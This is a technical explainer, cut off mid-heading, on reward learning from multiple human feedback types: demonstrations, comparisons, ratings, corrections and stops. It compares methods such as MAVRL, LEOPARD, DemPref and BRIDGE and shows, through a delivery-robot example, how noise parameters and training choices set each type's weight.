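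The average is over reward functions drawn from the approximate distribution. The divergence (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence) is zero if this distribution equals the prior, and grows as the two move apart. For the customer who walked route B and then preferred C, three possible distributions score as follows:

| Approximate distribution | Average log-likelihood | Divergence from the prior | Lower bound |
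|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | −3.23 | 0 | −3.23 |
| Certainty that w = 4 | −1.63 | 1.10 | −2.73 |
| The true posterior | −1.98 | 0.48 | −2.45 |

A distribution that puts all its probability on w = 4 fits the feedback best, but the penalty outweighs the better fit. The true posterior gets the highest possible score, and any other distribution scores lower by exactly its divergence from the posterior.

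Chan and van der Schaar used this approach for demonstrations alone, in a method called AVRIL, and Baur and colleagues extended it to several feedback types. MAVRL has two neural networks. The reward encoder, which all the feedback types share, takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. The auxiliary value function estimates action values, so that nobody has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each new guess about the reward. One round of training has six steps:

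1. Take a small batch of feedback of each type.
2. Run the reward encoder on every state and action in the batches.
3. Draw a reward for each from the bell curve with that mean and variance.
4. Compute the log-likelihoods. Comparisons and ratings use the drawn rewards, added up along each trajectory. Demonstrations and stops use the value function.
5. Compute the divergence from the prior, which is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for every reward.
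6. Compute the temporal-difference term (explained below), add everything up, and adjust both networks to improve the total.

Without the temporal-difference term, demonstrations would have no effect on the learned reward, because their likelihood depends only on the value function, which is a separate network. *X-KD* (2026) describes this as an inconsistency in AVRIL, since the likelihood in the evidence lower bound should depend on the reward. The temporal-difference term links demonstrations to the reward indirectly. For each move in the data, it subtracts the discounted value of the next action from the value of the current one and measures how probable the result is under the encoder's bell curve. If the value function implies a reward of −1 and the encoder predicts 3 with a small variance, the term is strongly negative, and training moves the two rewards closer together.

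Baur and colleagues subtract the value of the action taken next, which may not be the best one. If the robot moves from the depot to the hall and then back, correct action values give −3 − (−4) = +1 for the first move, although its reward is −1. An expert's demonstration rarely contains such a detour, but in the grid experiments, the trajectories for comparisons, ratings and stops came from a robot moving at random.

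On those grids, MAVRL took about 5 seconds to train, against about 155 for a sampler.

### Does MAVRL need hand-set weights?

Baur and colleagues say that their method removes the need to choose how much each feedback type should count. In their summary for general readers, they say that the model works this out itself. Their claim is correct for the product rule if the learner knows how noisy each feedback type is. The likelihoods then determine exactly how much influence one demonstration and 25 comparisons have, and an extra weight would only distort the result.

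Someone still has to supply the noise parameters, which act as weights on the different kinds of feedback. If the robot assumes β = 0.2 for the customer's comparison and keeps β = 1 for the demonstration, the posterior becomes 11%, 50% and 39%, and the best guess switches from w = 4 back to w = 1. MAVRL needs a β for comparisons, another for demonstrations, the cutpoints for ratings, and k and ρ for stops. Baur and colleagues note that a learner could also infer these parameters from the data. In their main experiments, simulated people gave feedback according to the same formulas, so suitable values were available from the start.

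Two more numbers multiply the last two parts of the objective:

objective = log-likelihoods − λ_KL × divergence from the prior + λ_TD × temporal-difference term.

This objective is an evidence lower bound only if λ_KL is 1, and the temporal-difference term isn't part of the bound. Comparisons and ratings affect the reward encoder directly, but demonstrations and stops reach it only through the temporal-difference term, so λ_TD partly determines how much they count. Baur and colleagues confirm that λ_TD must be above zero for these two types.

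The published objective also departs from the product rule in how it weights feedback. The product rule sums the log-likelihoods of every piece of feedback, so 256 comparisons contribute 256 terms. The published objective averages them within each feedback type, so 256 comparisons get the same total weight as 4 demonstrations. One of the hyperparameter searches included an option for importance weighting, presumably to make each type's weight proportional to its amount of feedback again.

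An automatic search chose λ_KL and λ_TD for each environment and each combination of feedback types, trying values between 0.001 and 2. In the experiments with equal feedback budgets, it ran 125 to 200 trials per combination and scored each trial by the resulting policy's return under the true reward function, which a real user would not have.

Baur and colleagues report that performance is stable over a broad range of both coefficients. But in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found that AVRIL's posterior was sensitive to its version of λ_TD. On a grid of nine squares, lowering the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.1 essentially returned the posterior to the prior, while raising it to 0.5 removed almost all the uncertainty in eight of the squares. On 100 larger grids, with the coefficient tuned in AVRIL's favour, AVRIL's 90% intervals contained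 the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 89% for a sampler's intervals.

The two findings are compatible, since a policy can perform well even if the learner is far too confident in the reward it inferred. Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL with demonstrations only, and MAVRL's other feedback types may make it less prone to overconfidence. But Bajgar and colleagues trace the overconfidence to AVRIL's value function, which has the same design as MAVRL's. It gives each action value a single estimate and so ties the reward to one policy. The method Bajgar and colleagues propose learns a distribution over action values, and its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time.

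## Converting all feedback to comparisons, or averaging separate reward models

A joint likelihood needs a separate model of how people give each type of feedback, and some of these models are slow to compute. Two shortcuts avoid much of this work. One converts all signals into preferences for one trajectory over another, so one formula applies to all of them. The other trains a separate reward model on each feedback type and averages their scores.

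Most feedback implies at least one comparison. If the delivery robot's customer never makes mistakes and walks route B, then B is at least as good as A and at least as good as C. Pushing the robot from route A onto route B implies only that B is at least as good as A. Larian and colleagues analyse this error-free case, in which each piece of feedback becomes one or more linear inequalities on the reward weights, such as w ≥ 1. In their simulation, five demonstrations narrowed down the weights more than five pieces of any other type, and five stop signals narrowed them down least. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because they can rank any two trajectories, including bad ones that no demonstrator would show.

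### Comparing feedback with altered copies

Mehta and Losey (2024), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, teach robot arms this way. When a person guides the arm through a task, the method generates slightly altered copies of the motion and assumes that the person's version is better than each of them:

altered trajectory = demonstrated trajectory + M × λ.

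Here λ is a list of random numbers, one per time step, and M is a matrix that spreads them smoothly along the path so the arm doesn't jerk. A neural network scores each state, and training raises the Bradley–Terry probability that the demonstration is preferred to its copies.

A correction gives two kinds of comparison. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop and the person pushes it aside. The corrected stretch of the motion should score higher than the stretch it replaced, and higher than altered copies of itself. The first comparison requires only that the push was an improvement, while the second requires that the person pushed the arm to about the right place, which is a riskier assumption. In the grocery-bag experiment of Li and colleagues, comparing the first push with altered copies could teach the robot that a misshapen bag is better than a slightly less misshapen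 one.

The method needs no altered copies for rankings, so if the person ranks four trajectories, it compares all six pairs. It then adds up the losses for demonstrations, corrections and rankings. The number of comparisons of each type determines that type's influence, and Mehta and Losey chose to give all three types equal importance.

The robot trains three networks on all the feedback and averages their scores. Every network's output lies between −1 and 1, so none can dominate the average. The robot retrains the networks after each new piece of feedback and then computes the highest-scoring motion directly, because learning by trial and error could be slow or dangerous with a person beside the arm. In simulation, combining all three types of feedback led to better motions than using the same amount of feedback from only one or two types.

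### LEOPARD

Brown, Ek and Mullins, in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, compare demonstrations with the robot's own attempts instead. Their method, LEOPARD, also accepts negative demonstrations, which are examples of what not to do. It puts all of this into one ordering:

negative demonstrations < the robot's trajectories < positive demonstrations.

If the person has also ranked the demonstrations within either group, the ordering includes those rankings. Each comparison between two trajectories forms a separate ordering, so each ordering stays consistent even if the person's comparisons contradict each other.

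For each trajectory τ in an ordering, LEOPARD applies the noisy-choice formula to a choice set containing τ and everything below it:

P(τ) = exp(β × reward of τ) ÷ (exp(β × reward of τ) + the sum of exp(β × reward) over the trajectories below τ).

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all trajectories and orderings. With only one trajectory below τ, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The sum covers only trajectories the learner has seen, so it stays small enough to compute exactly. In each round, the robot collects new trajectories, the person compares some of them, the reward network trains on all the data so far, and the robot trains on the new reward.

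The ordering doesn't suit every task. In a simulated task with a cliff, the robot's early attempts could be as bad as the negative demonstrations, so Brown, Ek and Mullins dropped the assumption that the robot's trajectories were better.

### An example with four trajectories

Suppose the delivery robot has tried routes A and C. The customer demonstrates route B, and also demonstrates route D as an example of what to avoid. Route D takes 5 minutes and crosses 4 rug tiles. The customer also says they prefer C to A. The demonstrations give the ordering D < {A, C} < B, and the comparison gives A < C.

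The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the likelihood, so each probability contributes one term. With β = 1, the terms are:

| | w = 1 | w = 2.5 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of A, B, C, D | −5, −5, −7, −9 | −9.5, −6.5, −7, −15 | −14, −8, −7, −21 |
| B above A, C and D | 0.767 | 0.505 | 1.314 |
| A above D | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| C above D | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| C above A (comparison) | 2.127 | 0.079 | 0.001 |
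| Total loss | 3.039 | 0.588 | 1.316 |

At w = 1, the reward function contradicts the comparison, and B only ties with A. At w = 4, it ranks C above the demonstrated route. At w = 2.5, it ranks every pair correctly.

Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that a loss below log 2, about 0.693, leaves no ordering violated. A loss below log 2 means that the likelihood, which is the product of all the pairs' probabilities, is above one half. If the reward function reverses or ties a pair, that pair's probability is at most one half, and so is the product, because no other probability can exceed one. The total loss at w = 2.5 is low enough for the guarantee. A higher loss still limits how badly any pair can be reversed. At w = 4, the theorem allows a reversal of just over 1 point, and C beats B by 1 point.

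The loss can be above log 2 even when all the pairs are in the right order, as at w = 2, where it is 0.731. The guarantee also becomes harder to reach with more feedback. With 100 comparisons, the reward function has to give each answer a probability of about 99.3% on average. If a customer has said both that A is better than B and that B is better than A, the loss can't fall below 2 × log 2. LEOPARD also normalises its loss during training and adds a penalty for abrupt changes in reward, so a training loss of 0.5 does not establish the guarantee.

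Two simpler formulas lack this property. One treats the demonstrations as a group and requires only that at least one be chosen over the robot's trajectories. The other compares the average reward of the demonstrations with that of the robot's trajectories. If two demonstrations score 20 and 0 and the robot's trajectory scores 5, both formulas give a loss below 0.01, even though the second demonstration scores lower than the robot's trajectory. LEOPARD's loss is about 5. The group formula also tends to reinforce chance differences in the initial scores, because the demonstration that already has the highest score gets the largest increase.

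LEOPARD assumes that a positive demonstration is better than anything the robot does, including in later rounds. If the robot discovered a courtyard route that takes 3 minutes and crosses no tiles, training would push that route's score below B's, even though the route is better than B for every customer in the example.

### What conversion loses

Converting ratings to comparisons discards their strength. If a customer gives three routes 5, 4 and 1 stars, the comparisons record only the order, and ratings of 3, 2 and 1 would produce the same comparisons. Two routes with the same number of stars produce no comparison. People can say how much better one option is than another, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites evidence that such graded comparisons work better than plain ones.

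A demonstration loses information too, because the person chose it over nearly everything they could have done, while the learner compares it with only a few alternatives. Brown, Ek and Mullins criticise Mehta and Losey's method for using only nearby ones. A distant alternative can be just as uninformative. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compare demonstrations with random behaviour, which worked better in their experiments than comparing them with other imperfect trajectories. For the delivery robot, what matters is whether the alternative trades minutes against tiles:

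| Route B compared with | P(B preferred) if w = 0 | if w = 1 | if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wobbly copy of B (4.5 minutes, 1 tile) | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Random wandering (30 minutes, 12 tiles) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Route A | 12% | 50% | 100% |
| Route C | 95% | 88% | 27% |

Comparing B with the wobbly copy or the random route gives no information about w, because B is better by a fixed or overwhelming margin whatever the customer thinks of the rug. Nearby copies are more useful for a robot arm, where bending the path can move the cup closer to the laptop or further away. LEOPARD learns about w from the demonstration only if the robot has tried a route such as A or C.

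Converting a stop signal to a comparison loses its timing. The comparison can record that freezing was better than carrying on, but not that the person watched three earlier steps without intervening. MAVRL's likelihood takes those earlier steps into account. Baur and colleagues object that conversion hides this kind of information and that some feedback cannot be converted.

The instruction "Keep off the rug" is hard to convert to a comparison because it doesn't name a trajectory. Jeon and colleagues can still handle it by scoring an instruction according to the average reward of the trajectories that comply with it. Brown, Ek and Mullins offer no ordering for instructions, for what a robot could infer from the state in which someone left a room, or for a push on a robot's arm. They can, however, rank the trajectory improved by a push above the original once the learner has recorded both.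 They tested only comparisons and demonstrations, and describe their orderings for other types of feedback as speculative.

### One reward model per feedback type

Training separate reward models avoids converting all feedback to one format. Metz and colleagues train six on simulated feedback, each with a loss that suits its feedback type. The models for ratings and descriptions (scores for groups of similar situations) learn to predict the given score by minimising squared error. The models for comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and comparisons of descriptions use the Bradley–Terry loss. A correction becomes a comparison between the original stretch of behaviour and an expert's attempt from the same starting point.

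A developer can add another feedback type to such a system without retraining the existing models. To get a single reward, Metz and colleagues either average the six models' predictions equally or give more weight to the more certain models. Each model contains four overlapping submodels, and the spread of their predictions measures the model's uncertainty. The combined reward matched the best single feedback type on one simulated robot but did no better than the average single type on another.

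### Why one model can dominate the average

The separate models' rewards have no common scale. In the Metz experiments, the rating model learns step rewards that add up to a score between 1 and 10 over segments of up to 50 steps, so the average for a full-length segment is at most 0.2 per step. The description model predicts the simulator's own rewards, and an expert in the running task HalfCheetah earns about 5 per step. For a comparison model trained on error-free comparisons, scaling up all the rewards always improves the fit, so their scale depends on when training stops.

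Suppose one model has learned from comparisons and another from ratings out of 100, and they score the three delivery routes as follows:

| Route | Comparison model | Rating model | Plain average | Average after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 20 | 9.5 | −1.31 |
| B | 1 | 60 | 30.5 | 0.84 |
| C | 0 | 70 | 35 | 0.46 |

The plain average gives C the highest score, as the rating model does, because the rating model's 10-point gap between C and B is larger than the comparison model's entire 2-point range. Normalising each model's scores, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, makes B's average the highest. In preliminary trials, Metz and colleagues normalised the predictions this way, using a running mean and standard deviation.

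Subtracting the mean can cause a different problem if the reward applies to each step and the robot can choose how many steps to take. In the building with the depot and the hall, the four moves have rewards of −1, −2, −1 and −5, with a mean of −2.25. Subtracting this mean raises the score of a round trip between the depot and the hall from −2 to +2.5, so the robot could earn more by going back and forth forever than by delivering the parcel. This doesn't happen in HalfCheetah, where every run has the same length.

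*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) points out that other ways of rescaling also have drawbacks. Averaging ranks removes the scale but also the size of each gap, and it would leave B and C tied in the table. Rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 is sensitive to outliers. If the rating model also scored a crash at −1,000, routes A, B and C would end up close together at 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00.

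Developers of language models face the same problem when they add up rewards for different goals, such as correctness and format. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that the result depends on whether developers normalise the rewards before or after adding them. Suppose a model gives two answers, each scored on two tests, and the first answer fails both. If the developer normalises the total, the second answer gets 0.71 whether it passes one test or two. If they normalise each test separately, it gets 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) normalises scores separately for the same reason that Metz and colleagues did, to stop one score from dominating.

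But putting scores on the same scale also gives them equal influence, even when some should count for more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that separate normalisation weakened training because being correct counted no more than avoiding redundancy. When the models all estimate the same reward, normalising can amplify noise. If the ratings contain almost no information, it stretches the rating model's small random differences until they count as much as real differences in the other models' scores.

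Reward models still need a common scale when their scores are weighted by certainty. Suppose the comparison model scores route B at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rating model scores it at 60 with a standard deviation of 6. If each weight is one divided by the standard deviation, the weighted average is 1.97. If the rating model's standard deviation doubles, the average falls to 1.49, even though neither model's score has changed. The submodels can also give the same wrong answer because they learn from the same feedback, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates may be poorly calibrated.

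A more basic problem is that averaging can produce a reward function that contradicts the feedback, even when the models' scales match perfectly. Together, the error-free customer's demonstration of B and preference for C over A put w between 1.67 and 3. A model trained only on the demonstration might learn w = 2, and one trained only on the comparison might learn w = 6, each fitting its own feedback perfectly. Their average is w = 4, which makes C the best route and contradicts the demonstration. A joint learner would look for a value that fits both pieces of feedback. Baur and colleagues found that MAVRL outperformed averaging in all four environments where they compared the two. They attribute this to mismatched scales and shaping, as well as averaging's failure to combine what the feedback types reveal.

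## Starting from demonstrations and refining with comparisons

Many systems learn from demonstrations first and then refine the result with comparisons. For example, chatbot developers train a model on human-written answers and then ask people to compare answers the model generates.

Demonstrations come first partly because one demonstration usually rules out more reward functions than one comparison does. A comparison has two possible answers, so it supplies at most 1 bit of information, while a demonstration picks one trajectory out of everything the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a grid with a rug and a goal. Comparing two routes that both reach the goal shows only whether the person minds the robot crossing the rug. A demonstration also shows that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, because many of the routes the person could have demonstrated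 don't reach it. When they had a simulated robot request whichever type of feedback was most informative, it requested demonstrations early on and comparisons later.

The other reason is that an untrained robot's trajectories are hardly worth comparing. The robot moves more or less at random, and two random trajectories tend to be bad in the same way. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had this problem with two video games in which points are rare. In many pairs of clips neither player scored, so there was no reason to prefer either clip, and comparisons alone led to no progress in these games.

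A demonstration isn't always more informative than a comparison. With only three delivery routes and β = 1, a demonstration should supply 0.64 bits about w, while comparing A with C should supply 0.76. The comparison should supply more because it leaves out B, the compromise that customers with quite different values of w might all choose. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* shows that which type of feedback is more informative can also depend on how reliable the teacher is.

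Demonstrations can also be hard to collect. Bıyık points out in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that adapting a general-purpose robot model to a new task usually takes hundreds of good demonstrations by remote control, which most people can't provide.

### DemPref

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method called DemPref. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and learns the weights as follows:

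1. Start with every set of weights equally likely, up to a fixed overall size.
2. Collect one or more demonstrations. Multiply the probability of each set of weights by exp(β × reward of the demonstration), and rescale.
3. Use the result as the prior for the comparisons.
4. Choose two trajectories and ask the person which is better.
5. Update the probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, and go back to step 4.

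Step 2 leaves out the denominator of the noisy-choice formula. The same omission made w = 0 look far too likely for the delivery robot.

In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate an estimate of the weights as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 with a robot arm.

Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. These amounts had worked about equally well with a simulated teacher. Participants judged that the arm did the task better after DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both).

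Many participants had trouble with the remote control. After learning from demonstrations alone, the arm often didn't reach for the target because it gave too much weight to avoiding the block. But participants did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

The questions themselves were also a problem. DemPref chose pairs for which the robot could not predict the answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that comparing a trajectory with itself gets the highest possible score under this rule. They choose questions by expected information gain instead:

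information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty about it.

A question about whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour scores close to zero, because the person can hardly tell the two apart. The robot stops asking when the burden of answering even the best question would outweigh the value of its information. In tests with 15 people in two simulators and 12 people with the real arm, participants found the new questions easier to answer.

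### Does the order matter?

Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before choosing the questions gives at least as much information, on average, as collecting them afterwards. The demonstrations are equally informative either way, but if they come first, the robot can use them to choose better questions.

Suppose the delivery robot gets one demonstration and one comparison. If the comparison comes first, the robot's best question is A against C. If the demonstration comes first and the customer demonstrates route A, the robot can almost rule out w = 4, so the best question becomes A against B, which helps separate w = 0 from w = 1. After a demonstration of B or C, the best question is still A against C. The robot can expect 0.98 bits of information in total from the two if the demonstration comes first and 0.94 bits if it comes second.

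The proof assumes that the person would give the same demonstration before or after answering comparison questions. A customer who has just answered ten questions about the rug might drive around it more carefully, which could make the later demonstration more informative. The proof also relies on the noisy-choice model.

When the robot asks several questions, it chooses each one by considering only the next answer, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a good sequence. A robot that planned the whole sequence perfectly could never do worse by waiting for the demonstration before asking, since it could still ask the questions it would have asked without the demonstration.

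In their simulations, the estimates were consistently more accurate with the demonstration first, but the differences were small. The demonstration was also close to perfect, since it was the highest-scoring trajectory in a large collection. Leaving it out made a much bigger difference, especially when the robot had asked only a few questions.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons in nine Atari games, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum of features. An expert played three to nine rounds of each game, and a game-playing network learned to imitate the expert's moves. It then played by itself while an annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips. A reward model learned from the comparisons, and the game-playing network trained on its rewards while the annotator kept comparing new clips.

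In some runs, the demonstrations also supplied comparisons without extra work. The system paired clips of the network's first attempts with clips of the expert and labelled the expert's clip as better. In most experiments, the annotator was a program that compared clips by the game's true score.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Adding demonstrations to comparisons typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The scores below are for six of the games, with 6,800 comparisons and, in the last column, the automatic ones as well:

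| Game | Human expert | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |

Demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore, although the network still scored well below the expert in those games. In Enduro, a racing game, the expert was relatively poor and the demonstrations held the network back. In Breakout, the expert never used the trick of sending the ball behind the wall, and the score fell when the expert's clips were labelled as better.

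Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether the finished reward model could train a new network without further comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new network did much worse than the original. It learned behaviour that the reward model scored highly but that lowered the true score. During normal training, the annotator would have seen such behaviour in new clips and marked it as worse. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of this kind only when the reward model was frozen, so comparisons need to continue while the policy is changing.

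### Three uses of a demonstration

DemPref uses a demonstration as a prior over rewards. The robot never has to copy it, and later comparisons can outweigh it.

A demonstration can also provide a starting policy. The robot first learns to imitate the person (behavioural cloning), and comparisons then refine its behaviour. Here the demonstration affects the reward only indirectly, by determining which trajectories people compare.

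Third, demonstrations can stay in the training data throughout. Ibarz and colleagues did this, and added a penalty whenever the network did not value the expert's move above the others by a set margin. This keeps pulling the policy towards the expert, even after comparisons have shown that something else is better.

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) uses demonstrations to limit which policies the robot may try. Its method, BRIDGE, first clones the demonstrator's behavior and estimates how the environment responds to actions. It then constructs a set of policies around the cloned one that should contain the demonstrator's true policy with high probability. From this set, it repeatedly picks the two policies whose comparison would be most informative and asks the person which resulting trajectory is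 better.

The guarantee limits regret, which is the total reward lost by trying policies that are worse than the best one. With n demonstrations and T comparisons, and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T ÷ √(n × γ_min).

Here γ_min is the probability of the rarest pair of situation and action that occurs in the demonstrator's behaviour. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves the second term. If the rarest manoeuvre occurs once in a thousand trips instead of once in a hundred, keeping that term the same takes ten times as many demonstrations.

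For a fixed number of comparisons, the regret approaches zero as the number of demonstrations grows. This is because the theorem assumes an optimal demonstrator, so cloning alone would find the best policy given enough demonstrations. The theorem therefore shows how demonstrations can reduce the number of comparisons needed, but not how comparisons can correct a demonstrator's mistakes. If a customer who hates wheel marks always drives over the rug because it is easier, more demonstrations will tighten the boundary around policies that drive over the rug. Macuglia and colleagues warn that too tight a boundary can exclude the best policy.

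BRIDGE also requires advance knowledge of which features of a trajectory matter. In four simulated tasks, it had lower regret than either cloning or comparisons alone. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) had already proved guarantees for a related method, which keeps the policy close to the cloned one and learns from comparisons collected beforehand.

### A confident prior from a clumsy demonstrator

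A bad demonstration can be worse than none. Suppose the delivery robot's customer has w = 4 but can't steer around the rug, and so demonstrates route A. At β = 1, the robot then gives w = 4 a probability of only 0.05%. Now the customer says, several times and judging afresh each time, that C is better than A:

| Answers that C is better than A | Probability of w = 4 with no demonstration | After one clumsy demonstration |
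|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 89% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 9% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 46% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 88% |

After one clumsy demonstration, the learner needs four comparison answers to get as far as one answer would have taken it without the demonstration. After three clumsy demonstrations, it would need about ten.

A lower β for demonstrations reduces the effect of a clumsy one. At β = 0.2, a single answer after one clumsy demonstration would bring the probability of w = 4 to 71%. Bıyık and colleagues used a β of 0.02 for demonstrations in most of their experiments. Even so, on the simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations were harder to produce, three demonstrations led to worse results than one, though still better results than none.

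Palan and colleagues propose including the demonstration in the questions. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the top-ranked of the three replaces it in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, the standard method then needed far more than 25 questions to match what this version achieved in 10, compared with about 20 when the demonstration was good.

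People often demonstrate some parts of a task well and neglect others. Someone carrying coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to stay away from the person sitting nearby. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) keep what the demonstrations show about the well-taught features and discard what they seem to show about the neglected ones. This makes the prior for the neglected features flat, so the comparisons have to determine them.

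In simulations where the demonstrator ignored one or two of four relevant features, the method improved the resulting reward by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%. The method also helped in a study with 12 people, but the researchers specified which feature had been neglected. Normally the method has to infer this from the demonstrations, and if it selects a feature that the person taught well, it discards good information.

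Asking for more demonstrations would mean more work for someone who has already struggled to give them. Merker and colleagues found that people rated answering comparisons as less physically demanding than guiding a robot arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload scale), but the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

### Forgetting the demonstrations

With exact Bayesian updating, the robot can't forget a demonstration, because its likelihood remains part of the posterior. But when a neural network trains on demonstrations and then on comparisons, the second stage changes the same parameters as the first and may overwrite what the network learned earlier. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* warns that information found only in the demonstrations might be lost this way, or never used.

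*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that refining a reward model learned from demonstrations worked much less well than keeping the model fixed and learning a correction to add to it. Its explanation is that the two stages minimise different losses, whose gradients differ in size and direction, so the second stage does not smoothly continue the first.

A policy can also forget. *FDPP* (2025) refined cloned robot policies with a reward learned from human preferences and a penalty for drifting away from the original policy. When the task was to push an object into place, a small penalty let the robot follow the preferences but made it much worse at the task, which the learned reward did not cover. With a large penalty, the robot hardly changed its behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes fine-tuning research in which forgetting grew in proportion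 to this drift, measured by KL divergence. Developers can therefore estimate how much a model has forgotten without retesting it on every old task.

Another remedy is to keep training on the demonstrations. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) does this while teaching a robot to prefer people's corrections to its own planned actions. But this also preserves the demonstrator's weaknesses. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the training that favoured the expert's moves, the score rose in Enduro, where the expert was poor, and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the network depended on the expert.

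## How much weight each feedback type gets

Because β acts as a weight, the β values the learner assumes can decide which of two conflicting pieces of feedback prevails. With β = 1 for both the demonstration and the answer, the delivery robot concluded that w was probably 4 after the customer walked route B and then preferred C to B. Now suppose the robot assumes that the customer demonstrates carefully (β = 4) but answers questions carelessly (β = 0.5).

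| | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of demonstrating B at β = 4 | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood of preferring C to B at β = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Posterior | 0.04% | 92% | 8% |
| Posterior with β = 1 for both | 2% | 22% | 76% |

The best guess has moved from w = 4 to w = 1, even though the customer has done nothing different. At β = 1, a customer with w = 4 would walk route B 27% of the time, although C is 1 point better. At β = 4, the same customer would walk B only 2% of the time, so the demonstration becomes strong evidence against w = 4. Most of this change comes from raising the demonstration's β. Raising it to 4 while leaving the comparison's β at 1 is enough to give w = 1 a probability of 82%. Lowering only the comparison's β to 0.5 leaves w = 4 ahead with 53%.

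Raising β is not quite like counting the feedback several times. It penalizes reward functions that contradict the feedback more heavily, but it makes the learner less sensitive to how strongly the remaining ones agree with it. Suppose the customer says that B is better than C. B leads by 3 points if w = 0 and by 2 points if w = 1, so the likelihoods at β = 1 are 0.95 and 0.88. Counting the answer twice squares them to 0.91 and 0.78, which widens the difference. At β = 4 both likelihoods are above 0.999, so the answer hardly helps distinguish the two values of w.

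### Weights in the training code

Even after every β is set, other choices in the training code affect how much each feedback type counts, such as how often the learner draws each type. If it has 1,000 comparisons and 10 demonstrations, and each training step uses 32 of each, then each demonstration is drawn 100 times as often as each comparison. Drawing every example equally often and multiplying the demonstration loss by 100 would have the same effect on average. Baur and colleagues point out that design choices such as sampling rates determine the balance between feedback types in Mehta and Losey's method.

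Length also implicitly affects weight, because a trajectory's reward is a sum over its steps. If one robot earns 0.1 points more per step than another, the gap is 3.2 points over a 32-step clip and 100 points over 1,000 steps. At β = 1, the modeled probability that a person picks the better robot is 96% for the short comparison and almost 100% for the long one. In Baur and colleagues' simulations, people instead compare the average reward per step, with β = 5. For a 32-step clip, this is equivalent to a β of only 0.16 on the total reward. Longer demonstrations also get more weight when the likelihood treats each move as a separate choice, because a demonstration of 100 moves contributes 100 terms.

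Brown, Ek and Mullins describe how LEOPARD weights feedback by trajectory length. It draws a separate batch from each source, divides that source's loss by the total length of the trajectories counted in the batch, and multiplies by the corresponding length for the whole dataset. Each source then gets roughly the weight it would have in a plain sum over all the feedback. In HalfCheetah, a demonstration lasts 1,000 steps and a comparison clip lasts 32. With 1,000 comparisons and one demonstration, the demonstration makes up 0.1% of the feedback items but gets 3% of the weight.

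The length of training also affects how much weight each feedback type gets. Demonstrations usually look very different from the robot's own behaviour, so LEOPARD's reward network quickly learns to tell the two apart. It takes longer to learn from comparisons between the robot's own attempts, so stopping early favours the demonstrations. Brown, Ek and Mullins train until the loss has changed by less than 10% three steps in a row.

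### Why overestimating β does more harm

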